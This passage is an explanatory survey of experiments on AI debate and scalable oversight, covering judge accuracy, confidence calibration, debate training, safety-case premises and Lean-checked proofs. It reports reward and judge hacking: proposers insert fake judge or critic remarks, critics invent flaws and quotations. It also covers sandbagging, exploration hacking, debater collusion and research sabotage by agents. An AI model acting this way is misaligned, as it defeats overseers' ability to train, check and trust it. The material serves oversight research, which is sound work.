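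Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested judges far weaker than the debaters. They gave pairs of strong models expert-level exam questions and kept 620 on which the two disagreed and one was right. Their main judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, answered only 19.6 per cent of these questions correctly on their own. After reading a debate, they answered 49.2 per cent correctly.

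That gain is smaller than it looks, because the debate also told the judges that the answer was probably one of two options, and choosing between them at random would have given 50 per cent. With two consultants who never saw each other's arguments, the judges reached 57.0 per cent, so the exchange between the debaters made the judges less accurate on average. On the hardest set of questions, accuracy after a debate ranged from 33 to 44 per cent, which is worse than choosing at random between the two options.

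Jiang and colleagues propose letting the models cooperate instead. After each turn, both models look for the crux, the premise or step on which their disagreement depends. Each then decides whether to keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and the judge then reads the exchange. This raised accuracy to 62.1 per cent.

The judge contributed little to that result. The models reached agreement in at least 96 per cent of cases, and in tests with GPT-4o-mini the judge accepted all but 2 of 607 agreed answers. The method is therefore close to a peer debate whose result the judge approves. An overseer who always accepted the better model's answer in each pair would have been right 64.6 per cent of the time. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the models honestly look for the truth, whereas judged debate is meant to work even if one of them lies. With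 stronger judges, ordinary debate did about 3 points better than their method.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimate how quickly oversight fails as the gap widens. They treat it as a game between an overseer and a stronger system and measure ability by Elo ratings, as chess players do. Under the standard Elo formula, a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to win about

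1 / (1 + 10^(400/400)) = 1/11

of the games. A 400-point gap in general ability need not mean a 400-point gap at a particular oversight game, so Engels and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each of four games. They then calculated how often oversight would succeed across such a gap, using the best number of intermediate overseers. The result was 51.7 per cent for debate, 13.5 for the deception game Mafia, 10.0 for a game about backdoors hidden in code, and 9.4 for a game they call Wargames. Debate did far better than the others but would still fail nearly half the time, and all four rates fall further as the supervised system becomes stronger.

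A research note from November 2026 also found little or no benefit from debate over a lone judge in spotting sabotaged research.

### Whether confidence shows which verdicts to trust

If a judge's confident verdicts are nearly always right, an overseer can accept those and send the rest to an expert. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, human judges were at least 75 per cent sure of their verdicts on 65 per cent of the debated questions, and 94 per cent of those verdicts were right.

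Other experiments had less encouraging results. When Michael and colleagues' judges were at least 95 per cent sure after a debate, they were right only 88 per cent of the time. In Carro and colleagues' data, keeping only verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 raised accuracy from 61.3 to 75.0 per cent, but this meant discarding almost three quarters of the verdicts.

Consultancy is worse in this respect because it can make people more confident without making them more accurate. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 after consultancy, while accuracy fell slightly. Rahman and colleagues measured how well confidence matched accuracy using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability a person states and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower scores are better. Their participants scored 0.231 after debate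 and 0.335 after consultancy. Always saying 50 per cent scores 0.25, so an overseer would have done better to assume 50 per cent every time than to rely on the confidence participants stated after consultancy.

Language models' confidence ratings are even less reliable. Khan and colleagues found that their model judges were consistently overconfident, while people judging the same debates tended to be underconfident.

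### Accuracy and the reward for telling the truth

In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue that judge accuracy is the wrong measure if the purpose of debate is to train honest models. They imagine a judge who believes whatever a model says. If the model tells the truth 95 per cent of the time, the judge is right just as often, whereas the people who judged Khan and colleagues' debates were right 88 per cent of the time. But the model would get the same reward for lying, so the judge provides no oversight.

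They propose to measure how much better a model does by telling the truth. An experimenter runs each question twice, instructing the model to argue for the true answer in one run and the false answer in the other. The agent score difference is

log(*p*₁) − log(*p*₂)

Here *p*₁ is the probability the judge gives to the true answer after hearing the model argue for it, and *p*₂ is the probability the judge gives to the false answer after hearing the model argue for that one. If *p*₁ is 0.8 and *p*₂ is 0.6, the difference ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂ is about 0.29. If the judge believes everything, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is 0.

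The two probabilities don't have to add up to 1, because they come from separate conversations. But in a debate between identical copies of a model that write their arguments at the same time, both runs produce the same transcript. A judge who gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 must then give the false one 0.2, and the difference between their natural logs is 1.39. Accuracy and the reward for honesty therefore rise and fall together in this kind of debate, but not in consultancy, so comparing debate with consultancy by accuracy alone can be misleading.

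When Kenton and colleagues let consultants choose which answer to argue for, the judge was about equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen correctly or not. A consultant rewarded for convincing the judge would therefore have had no reason to be right. Adding an opponent made the judge slightly less accurate when the first debater had chosen the right answer, and much more accurate when it had chosen the wrong one. Someone who only wants good answers from a model that is usually right may prefer the consultant, but for training, the opponent is worth the small loss in accuracy.

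Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried their measure on 100 grade-school mathematics problems with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They used a version with squared errors instead of logarithms, so the scores can't be compared with those above. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, and consultancy between 0.28 and 0.37. The baseline, a judge who heard no arguments, scored 1.24. This is the reward a model would get for agreeing with whatever the judge already thought. Debate's lead over the baseline is small, much as in Kenton and colleagues' accuracy results, and one small experiment with easy questions can't establish it firmly.

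The measure depends on models that lie when told to, and a model with its own reasons for deceiving the judge might lie better. Like accuracy, the measure is also an average. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues recommend looking at the worst scores too, because a single piece of vulnerable code that gets past the judge could let a model copy itself out of its developer's control. None of the experiments in this section measured how well judges do against a debater that searches for the claims on which they are most easily fooled.

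The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Before" means the judge's own answer before the debate.

| Setting | Comparison | Effect of debate |
|---|---|---|
| Story open for 90 seconds, human judges (Parrish and colleagues) | Excerpts without arguments | No clear gain |
| Hidden story, human debaters and judges (Michael and colleagues) | Consultancy | 84, against 74 |
| Hidden story, GPT-4 debaters, human judges (Michael and colleagues) | Consultancy | 78, against 80 |
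| Hidden story, model debaters, human judges (Khan and colleagues) | No help | 88, against 60 |
| Hidden story, model debaters and judges (Khan and colleagues) | No help | 76, against 48 |
| Nothing hidden, model judges (Kenton and colleagues) | Direct answering | Small gain or none for moderately weaker judges |
| COVID-19 claims, human judges (Rahman and colleagues) | Before | From 63.2 to 70.1 |
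| Unfamiliar science, human judges (Carro and colleagues) | Before | From 41.3 to 57.6 |
| Unfamiliar science, related question, human judges (Carro and colleagues) | Before | From 50.6 to 58.4, not significant |
| Unfamiliar science, GPT-5.2 as judge (Carro and colleagues) | Before | From 84.9 to 90.4 |
| Unfamiliar science, Gemma-3-4B as judge (Carro and colleagues) | Before | From 72.3 to 47.5 |
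| Expert exam questions, much weaker model judges (Jiang and colleagues) | Two independent consultants | 49.2, against 57.0 |

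## Training models to win debates

Training can find whatever easily fools a judge. In reinforcement learning, a model answers each question several times, each answer gets a score called the reward, and training makes answers with higher rewards more likely. After many thousands of questions, the model does more of whatever earned high rewards, whether or not its developers wanted that.

In debate training, the judge's verdict determines the reward. In a 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues had a proposer solve a mathematics problem, a critic attack the solution, and a judge model vote eight times on whether the final answer was right. If six votes favour the proposer, it receives *r* = 6/8 = 0.75, and the critic receives 1 − *r* = 0.25. A single model plays both roles under different prompts and learns from both roles.

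Suppose the model writes a clumsy solution with the right answer and a polished one with a wrong answer. Without a critic, the judge accepts the clumsy solution in five of eight votes and the polished one in six, so training favours the wrong answer. A critic then attacks both solutions and finds a false line in the polished one, which drops to two votes, while the clumsy one drops to four. Training now favours the right answer, even though the judge still rejects it half the time. The critic only has to take more votes away from wrong solutions than from right ones.

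In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model supplies the reward. When a task has an answer key, developers can instead use reinforcement learning from checkable answers, in which a program compares each answer with the key. Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage, and judge hacking is one form of it. Developers use AI feedback despite this risk because many tasks have no answer key and people can't keep up with the volume. Kenton and colleagues point out that a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens.

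In this setup, the deployed model gives only the proposer's first answer. The critic and the judge serve to improve the training signal, so users never see a debate.

### What a judge teaches on its own

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested training without a critic. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, solved grade-school word problems and then judged its own answers without seeing the right ones. Zhou trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted to those it had rejected. Afterwards, it accepted 94 per cent of its answers, up from 72 per cent, but the share that were right stayed at about 20 per cent.

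The model's wrong answers had become more convincing to other judges too. A larger model from the same family, Qwen3-14B, accepted 57 per cent of the wrong answers that the small model gave before this training and 77 per cent of those it gave afterwards. For Gemma-3-12B, which comes from a different developer, the share rose from 76 to 92 per cent. When Zhou used the unanimous verdict of three judges from different families as the reward, the share of wrong answers that all three accepted still rose from 41 to 73 per cent.

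A judge can at worst accept every answer, so the gap between the share it accepts and the share that are right can't exceed the share that are wrong. With 20 per cent of answers right, the gap could reach 80 points, and Zhou measured 74. Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by having the model answer with little reasoning. When the model could reason at length, about 84 per cent of its answers were right and the gap was only 9 points. So this kind of training is most dangerous on problems that the model usually gets wrong. Even on those problems, judge hacking appeared in only three of five training runs with Gemma-3-12B as both solver and judge.

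Zhou found that judges able to solve a problem themselves accept far fewer wrong answers if they must write down their own answer before making any comparison. A judge told to recompute the answer as part of its check accepted 71.9 per cent of the wrong answers, but only 1.2 per cent when it had to write down its own answer first. A judge that follows this rule accepts a wrong answer only if it independently makes the same mistake, and this judge solved 93 per cent of the problems. On programming problems, the rule helped larger judges but made a very small one slightly worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong. The rule is least useful for problems the overseer cannot solve, which are the ones that most need debate.

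### Debaters trained on hidden stories

In 2024, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported the first experiment to show that debate training can make a judge more accurate. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, debated questions about stories that the judge had not read. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo trained on human verdicts. At each turn, the debater drafted two speeches, and training made it favour the one that left the judge more confident in its side.

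Judges were 4 percentage points more accurate with debaters at the end of training than with debaters that had only imitated earlier transcripts. Training consultants the same way made them more convincing but did not make judges more accurate. The trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before, while the trained consultants seemed to quote less and mostly repeated themselves in their second speech. The debaters' success also carried over much better than the consultants' to a judge they had not trained with, which suggests that the consultants had learned quirks of their own training judge.

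Replies to the opponent apparently contributed little, since judges were equally accurate after one-turn debates, in which neither side could respond. Debaters also defended assigned answers, half of which were wrong. The experiment therefore shows that training can produce debates more useful to a judge, but not that it teaches a model to choose the right answer.

### A weaker judge with and without a critic

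In Kenton and colleagues' 2026 experiment, the proposer chose its own answer. The debaters were copies of one Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The judge could solve about 67 per cent of them on its own. The debater model started slightly below that and soon overtook the judge. The researchers used an answer key only to measure the results and to train one comparison model.

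Kenton and colleagues track the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when verdicts always match the truth and 0 when they are unrelated to it. With hits, misses and false alarms counted as for the F1 score, and a correct rejection meaning a wrong answer that the judge rejects, the coefficient is

(hits × correct rejections − false alarms × misses) / √(accepted × rejected × right × wrong)

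where the last four terms are the total numbers of accepted, rejected, right and wrong answers. Suppose 700 of 1,000 answers are right, and the judge accepts 630 of these and 90 of the 300 wrong ones. The coefficient is 0.61. If training then teaches the proposer to sound more convincing, the judge may accept 680 right answers and 240 wrong ones. The average reward rises from 0.72 to 0.92, but the coefficient falls to 0.29 and the proposer is no better at mathematics.

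This is roughly what happened without a critic. The reward kept rising while the judge's correlation with the truth fell steadily, and the proposer's accuracy peaked and then declined. With a critic, the correlation held up much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak.

Peak accuracy on problems held out of training was 72.6 per cent without a critic, 74.7 with one, and 77.3 for a model trained on checkable answers. Debate therefore recovered

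(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 0.45

or 45 per cent of the gap between training with a lone judge and training with an answer key. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate's peak is really the higher one at 99.87 per cent, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident, because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. There were only four debate runs, three runs without a critic and one with checkable answers.

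They consider the stability more important than the two points of extra accuracy. A developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks, so it wouldn't know when to stop training. But the debate runs also used a quarter of the learning rate, and only about half of their training examples improved the proposer's solutions. Slower training may itself delay judge hacking, so the critic may not be the only cause of the stability.

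### How the lone proposer won

In one problem from late in training without a critic, a boss adds nine letters to a pile in numerical order during the day, and a secretary types the top one whenever there is time. By lunch, letter 8 has been typed. In how many orders could the secretary type the remaining letters in the afternoon? The proposer answered 128, one for each subset of the first seven letters that might still be on the pile.

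That answer wrongly assumes that letter 9 always arrives next and is typed first. The secretary may have typed it before lunch, or it may arrive after some of the others have been typed. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, there are *k* + 2 possible orders, and adding these up over all possible sets of remaining letters gives 704. The proposer's solution included remarks such as "Bob can't find flaws", although Bob was the critic's name and this condition had no critic. The judge went through the argument, repeated the mistake and accepted the answer. A critic could have exposed the mistake in one sentence by describing an afternoon on which letter 5 is typed before letter 9 arrives.

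Comments written as if by the judge or the critic appeared in about 90 per cent of solutions 30 per cent of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60 per cent. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. In a test with less training data, Kenton and colleagues found that skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems better than skill at mathematics. They suggest this is because a judge makes the same exploitable errors on many questions, whereas each kind of problem needs its own mathematics. If so, a few exploitable questions in the training data could affect a model's behaviour on many others.

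### What the critic learned

The trained critic found real mistakes. In one debate, the proposer calculated a minimum from a value that three real numbers couldn't produce under the problem's conditions. The critic pointed this out in fewer than 100 words, and the judge confirmed it by working through the algebra. But the critic also learned to complain about the wording of problems, for example by asking whether a number had to be real. Early in training, it often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did.

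Kenton and colleagues tried two prompts for the critic. One told it to confirm correct solutions and warned that misleading the judge would be a failure. The other told it to present the strongest evidence against the solution. Both led to the same behaviour, because the critic's reward depended only on how many votes went against the proposer.

Without a limit on length, the critic's objections grew longer until it won almost every debate, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. When the critic wins every time, the reward is useless because right and wrong solutions both score close to zero. The researchers therefore penalised critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. They think that a critic trained without such restrictions will probably hack the judge by default. Even the longest limit may be too short for a critic to explain a subtle error.

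Even with the limits, the critic used bold type and capital letters and demanded that the judge reject the solution because of some catastrophic flaw. Kenton and colleagues tolerate a dishonest critic in principle, because they care only about whether the proposer's first answer is right. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues a case regardless of guilt. Tolerating dishonesty makes sense if the aim is a more accurate model. But someone who wants to rely on a particular answer could learn little from the debates that trained the model, because the critic would have attacked a right answer too.

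### A weakened judge and dishonest instructions

To test whether a worse judge benefits more from debate, Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its written response to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the proposer quickly learned to exploit this judge. A critique slowed the decline in the judge's correlation with the truth, and letting the proposer reply slowed it further. With the reply, the proposer became nearly as accurate as it had with the normal judge and no reply. Adding a reply had made no difference with the normal judge.

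The debates got worse. The critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and the proposer responded in capital letters with accusations of its own. Still, the judge was more accurate when the proposer could reply, and the proposer's first answer was correct more often. The extra turn therefore improved the training signal, although it didn't make either debater more honest.

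In another test, the prompt told the proposer to give a wrong answer and hide the mistake. Its accuracy started much lower but reached a similar peak, because solving the problem was an easier way to win votes than defending an error. At first it sometimes revealed its instructions, writing in one case that it was supposed to give a wrong answer. When the critic was also told to mislead a weakened judge, the critic kept inventing errors throughout training, but the proposer still reached about the same peak accuracy. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test. The model could ignore a prompt without penalty, whereas a model that had learned deception in earlier training might be much harder to correct.

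To find out why the critic's reward stopped rising so early, they also trained critics against a fixed proposer, this time using the answer key. They rewarded one critic for classifying solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do this reasonably well. They rewarded another for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, and it improved only slowly. So the model could learn to recognise wrong solutions but had trouble convincing the judge. The judge may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or may have changed its verdict too rarely. In either case, a better critic would not help much unless the judge also improved.

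### A critic that made the judge reject right answers

In a similar experiment from the same year, which Kenton and colleagues compare with their own, the proposer improved while the judge got worse. The debater was Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, and the weaker of the two judges was Llama 3.1 8B. The problems came from MATH, an older and easier set of competition questions. In the longer version of the debate, the critic spoke twice and also spoke last.

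The critic learned to make harsh, spurious objections to nearly everything. In the longer debates, it first said that the solution appeared correct, then attacked it in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions. This happened faster with Llama as the judge than with a judge as capable as the debaters.

The proposer could still improve because the training compared attempts at the same problem. If the judge gives right solutions an average reward of 0.20 and wrong ones 0.10, training still makes right solutions more likely, even though the judge rejects most of them. With the weaker judge, the proposer was more accurate than one trained without a critic but less accurate than one trained on checkable answers. The training would stop working if the critic became so persuasive that right and wrong solutions received the same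 reward, as seems to have happened in Kenton and colleagues' runs without a word limit.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference in results mainly to the task. The Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH problems and judge most solutions correctly, so the researchers had limited each response, including its reasoning, to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement. Bluffing may be easier than finding an error when a critic has so little space to reason. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the critic could reason privately without a length limit, and only the text shown to the judge was limited. They also trained all of the model's parameters, on harder problems. Because all of these differed at once, nobody can say which of them kept the judge from getting worse.

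### Whether the critic needs training too

The case for debate training assumes that both sides improve together. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested this assumption in 2026 without training any models. It generated 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of every solution and, in some debates, 20 rebuttals to every critique. A weaker judge scored each combination. The group then calculated what would happen if the proposer submitted the best-scoring of *n* solutions and the critic submitted the most damaging of *m* critiques. This method, called best-of-*n* selection, imitates the pressure of training. Raising *n* or *m* alone shows what happens when one side gets better at winning and the other doesn't.

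The 28 questions covered programming, visual puzzles and formal mathematics, and most of the reported debates used Claude Sonnet 4.6. On the programming questions, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone made the proposer win more often but answer less accurately. Adding a critic reversed the loss of accuracy. Adding a rebuttal helped further on the programming questions and the puzzles, but made the proposer less accurate in formal mathematics. There, letting the proposer think for longer worked better than debate.

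In all three areas, a critic whose critiques had been selected to win did only about as well as one that simply followed its prompt. This may be because the questions were too easy or the selection too weak. The debaters also could not reason privately, so critics often announced several supposed flaws, took them back, and lost credibility with the judge before reaching a real one.

Kim (2026), in *Does the Competitive Component of Adversarial Self-Play Improve Legal Reasoning?*, also found no benefit from an opponent. Kim trained one model to write legal arguments that would survive an adversary's attack, with a program checking both sides' citations. Another model was trained in the same way without the adversary. A separate judge that didn't know which model had written which argument preferred the first model's arguments 28 times and the second's 29 times, with nine ties. A follow-up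 with a stronger adversary ended 32 to 32. An early advantage of 29 per cent, based on 18 cases, disappeared when Kim added 11 more. The study is too small to rule out a useful effect, since 28 wins out of 57 is compatible with a true win rate from about 36 to 62 per cent.

In contrast, Kenton and colleagues concluded that training both the proposer and the critic is essential, after preliminary tests in which fixed critics did no better than having no critic. The two findings may be compatible, because best-of-*n* selection can only choose among answers that a model already gives, while a model in a long training run can learn new ways to get past a fixed critic. Arcadia Alignment also suggests that a better critic may matter only once the proposer has learned to beat a fixed one.

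### Rewarding real objections

A debate critic gets the same reward for an invented flaw as for a real one if the judge believes it. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) ran into a related problem in *DeepSeekMath-V2* when they trained a model to grade mathematical proofs written in natural language. Experts scored each proof 0, 0.5 or 1, and the grader's reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and the experts' score. So a grader that gave a flawed proof the right score got full reward even if it had made up the flaws it listed.

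They dealt with this by training a second model to check the marker's criticisms. This model decides whether each alleged flaw exists and whether the flaws justify the score. The marker's reward became the product

reward for the score × quality of the criticisms

so a marker that gave the right score but whose criticisms rated only 0.5 earned half as much as before. The average quality of its criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate. The model that had supplied the training reward also measured this improvement, so some of it may reflect criticisms that are good at satisfying that model.

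Shao and colleagues argue that checking an alleged flaw is easier than finding one, which is also the idea behind judged debate. They used this idea to mark new proofs without experts. Several models mark each proof, and others vote on whether the reported flaws are real. A proof gets full marks if the vote confirms none of the flaws, and a low score if it confirms enough of the lowest-scoring reports. Unclear cases go to an expert or are discarded. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human marking entirely, and spot checks showed that its marks agreed well with those of experts.

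A similar check might discourage the spurious objections that critics learn to make in debate training. But Shao and colleagues could build theirs only because experts had first graded both the proofs and the criticisms. On questions that no expert can grade, the model that checks the objections needs another reliable source of training, and the critic may learn to fool that model too.

### What a safety case would need

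A developer might want to use debate training as evidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe to deploy in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection, sends back something like a research paper after about 12 hours, and is then reset.

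The argument has four main claims: training has taught the debaters to play close to their best; a model that plays this well gives wrong answers at most a small, known fraction of the time; continued debate training during use keeps the error rate low; and errors at this rate can't add up to a disaster.

The second claim relies on an imaginary debate that covers every possible argument, with people judging every branch. Buhl and colleagues assume that this would nearly always reach the truth, and that a real debate, which follows only one branch, would reach the same verdict. For this they need a protocol that obfuscated arguments can't defeat, and they propose prover-estimator debate, which works only for stable arguments. They also need judges without large systematic errors, because a model could learn to exploit those errors.

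The first claim fails if a model avoids trying strategies that training would reinforce, a behavior researchers call exploration hacking. If a model never gives its best answers to certain questions, training can't reward those answers and make them more common. Kenton and colleagues raise the related worry that two misaligned debaters could cooperate to fool the judge. They hope to prevent this by starting debate training before a model is inclined to collude.

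Brown, Kirch and colleagues tested how well training removes deliberate underperformance in small models. They first taught a critic to accept false statements about health while still challenging falsehoods on other topics. They then trained it with judges that varied in how reliably they penalised this behaviour. The critic recovered more slowly with less reliable judges, and even with a perfect judge it had not fully recovered by the end of training.

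In a second experiment, both debaters were instructed to answer health questions wrongly, and their accuracy recovered more slowly when debates were longer. This happened because what the models learned on other topics no longer carried over to health, which made up only about 14 per cent of the training questions. The debaters hadn't fooled the judges, who usually noticed the wrong answers. When health questions made up half of the training set, accuracy recovered equally fast on health and other questions. A developer could increase the share of questions on a topic in this way only if it knew which topics a model was underperforming on.

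The table sets the premises of the safety case against the evidence from these experiments.

| Premise | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| The debaters play close to their best | In Kenton and colleagues' runs, both sides stopped improving against each other about 40 per cent of the way through, but the critic had trouble convincing the judge even when trained with an answer key |
| They don't hold back in training | Brown and colleagues found that training removes underperformance slowly when judges are weak or debates are long |
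| Playing well means answering correctly | Debate raised accuracy in Kenton and colleagues' mathematics problems, but about a quarter of the answers were still wrong |
| The judge has no large systematic errors | Critics hacked the judge until Kenton and colleagues limited their length |
| The error rate stays low in use | Not tested |
| The setting can tolerate the remaining errors | Not tested |

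The model trained on checkable answers was also wrong on more than a fifth of the problems, so the error rate in the third row is not by itself evidence against debate. But Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, so their argument depends on a low error rate whatever the cause. None of these experiments tested the protocol they have in mind. The debates had at most a few turns and did not break claims down into smaller ones, so they provide no evidence about obfuscated arguments.

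The last premise depends on how errors are distributed as well as on how many there are. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions in each run, 0.1 per cent of its actions are harmful, and sabotage requires ten harmful actions in the same run. If errors occur independently, about one run in ten million contains that many. But an agent that takes ten harmful actions in a tenth of its runs and none in the rest has the same average error rate, and its sabotage succeeds 10 per cent of the time.

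Buhl and colleagues assume the worst about each error. They would have a separately trained checker debate every finished paper several times and discard any paper that failed once. Repeating the debate would help much less if all the runs missed the same errors. They restrict their argument to settings where serious harm takes many wrong actions, and they conclude that the argument isn't strong with current techniques.

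## Adding steps that a machine can check

A debate's verdict depends on the judge and sometimes on how the debate is presented. For example, Suttle and Lillis's model judges changed many of their decisions when the parties appeared in reverse order. By contrast, everyone who checks a certificate, such as 7 × 13 for the claim that 91 is composite, gets the same result.

Debaters can build such checks into their arguments. The table lists four kinds, from the weakest to the strongest.

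| Step | What a successful check shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A quotation matched to its source | The words are in the source | Whether the context changes their meaning, and whether the source is right |
| An input on which a program fails | The program is wrong for that input | What the program should have returned, if its specification is unclear |
| A computation run again | This program and these data give this number | Whether they are the right data and the right calculation |
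| A formal proof | The formal statement follows from the listed axioms | Whether the formal statement means what the debater's sentence meant |

In the birthday debate, for example, a judge who can't multiply 22 fractions can have a computer do it and get 0.493. The judge still has to decide whether those are the right fractions, which depends partly on whether birthdays are spread evenly over the year.

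### A test input that settles a dispute

The judges in the programming debates run by Elasky and colleagues read programs but never ran them. One problem is to find, for a given number *n*, the fewest grid points you have to block to cut off every point within distance *n* of the origin from the points further away. If *n* is 0, only the origin is within that distance, so blocking it is enough and the answer is 1.

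The proposer's program starts with *m* = 1, doubles *m* while it is smaller than *n*, and then prints 4 × *m*. In its last speech, the critic objected that for *n* = 0 the program prints 0 instead of 1. The judge answered with a table in which the program had a special case for *n* = 0 and printed 1. The program has no such case, but the judge accepted the program with a confidence of 0.99.

Running the program would have settled the dispute over its output. With *n* = 0, *m* is already larger than *n*, so the program never doubles it and prints 4 × 1 = 4. The critic had the output wrong too, but the program is still incorrect because the right answer is 1. The judge only has to work out that answer from the problem, without deciding which debater to believe.

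Running programs also protects a proposer who is right. In another debate, the critic worked through a correct program by hand, forgot a line that lowers a counter, and reported an output of −1 where the program prints 3. When the proposer pointed out the line, the critic repeated the faulty calculation. Critics objected to correct programs in 3.0 to 10.7 per cent of the programming debates, depending on the pairing.

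A single failing input proves a program wrong, but passing tests prove it right only if they cover every possible input. If a program fails on one input in 10,000, a hundred random tests will all pass 99 per cent of the time. Finding an input that exposes the error can be harder for a critic than writing a correct program. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (2025) found that the best reasoning models of the time could solve nearly half of a set of programming problems but were much worse at finding inputs that broke subtly wrong solutions, even when they could run code. Models have improved greatly since then, but a critic's failure to find a counterexample is still only weak evidence that none exists.

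The tests can also be wrong. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported debates on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks. They found that 171 tasks had broken tests and 208 had ambiguous specifications. The debates often exposed problems that consultancy missed. Repairing the tasks raised judges' accuracy by 20 to 25 percentage points.

The same debates were a poor way to decide whether a program worked. When two GPT-5-mini debaters each proposed a solution, the judge accepted wrong solutions 90 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 30 per cent when it saw only the solutions. This suggests using tests to decide whether a program passes and having debaters argue about whether the tests are right.

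### How Lean checks a proof

A formal proof can cover every input at once. Lean treats such proofs as data. In many programming languages, every piece of data has a type, such as "whole number" or "list", and the language rejects a program that supplies a list where a number is needed. In Lean, a mathematical statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is a piece of data of that type.

In Lean, a proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Applying this function to a proof of A proves B. Lean's small core program, the kernel, checks that the function accepts proofs of A, that the object supplied is a proof of A, and that the result has type B. It checks the whole proof this way, however long, and accepts it only if the final type matches the stated theorem.

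The kernel checks a proof the same way whether a person, a search program or a language model wrote it, and explanations in the file don't affect the result. An obfuscated argument can't pass because the kernel checks every step, so nobody has to guess which one is false. However, the debater has to write the whole argument formally, which may take far more work than writing it in prose.

Users can also have Lean list the axioms a theorem depends on. Most of Lean's mathematics uses three standard axioms. An additional one may mean that someone has assumed what they were supposed to prove.

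The kernel can also have bugs. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) reports that AI agents have become very effective at finding them. Lean now comes with four additional checkers, so that a false proof would have to get past several programs with different weaknesses. One of them, con-leche, has a formal proof that its checking method is consistent if set theory is. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026), who created con-leche, reports not having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to.

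### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean. Someone who read one line per second without stopping would need more than six months. The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day, on four grounds:

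1. The formal statement is correct. It belongs to Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement. Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with the one in Mathlib and found them identical.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's official kernel and several independent checkers accepted it.

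The checkers worked on an exported file that contains only the proof, so malicious code in the original files couldn't have interfered with the checking. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports a separate run in which all 175,187 modules compiled and the main theorems depended only on the three standard axioms.

The community could accept the argument without anyone finding it convincing. Anyone who doubted the result could run the checkers again, and a persuasive explanation could not have gotten a false step past them. However, the certificate doesn't explain why the hypothesis is true, and the Lean community expects mathematicians to spend time working out the new ideas in the proof.

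People still had to read the statement, which is only a few lines long, plus the definitions it uses. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published a formal statement of the hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before the proof appeared, so Alpöge could not choose a convenient one. The checkers thus reduced a claim backed by 17 million lines to something a specialist can inspect, and judged debate is meant to do the same.

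### When the formal statement means something else

Few claims come with a formal statement that experts vetted in advance. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, shows how easily a translation into Lean can go wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if *n* is at least 3. An obvious Lean version says the same about all "natural numbers", but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

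People would soon notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. If the translator typed *a* in place of *b*, the theorem would become the weaker claim that 2aⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers. This has a short proof, which Lean would correctly accept.

Finding such a mistake can take a lot of reading. One formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a major theorem in algebra, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. OpenAI released Lean code for 290 of its mathematical results, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed it did, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so.

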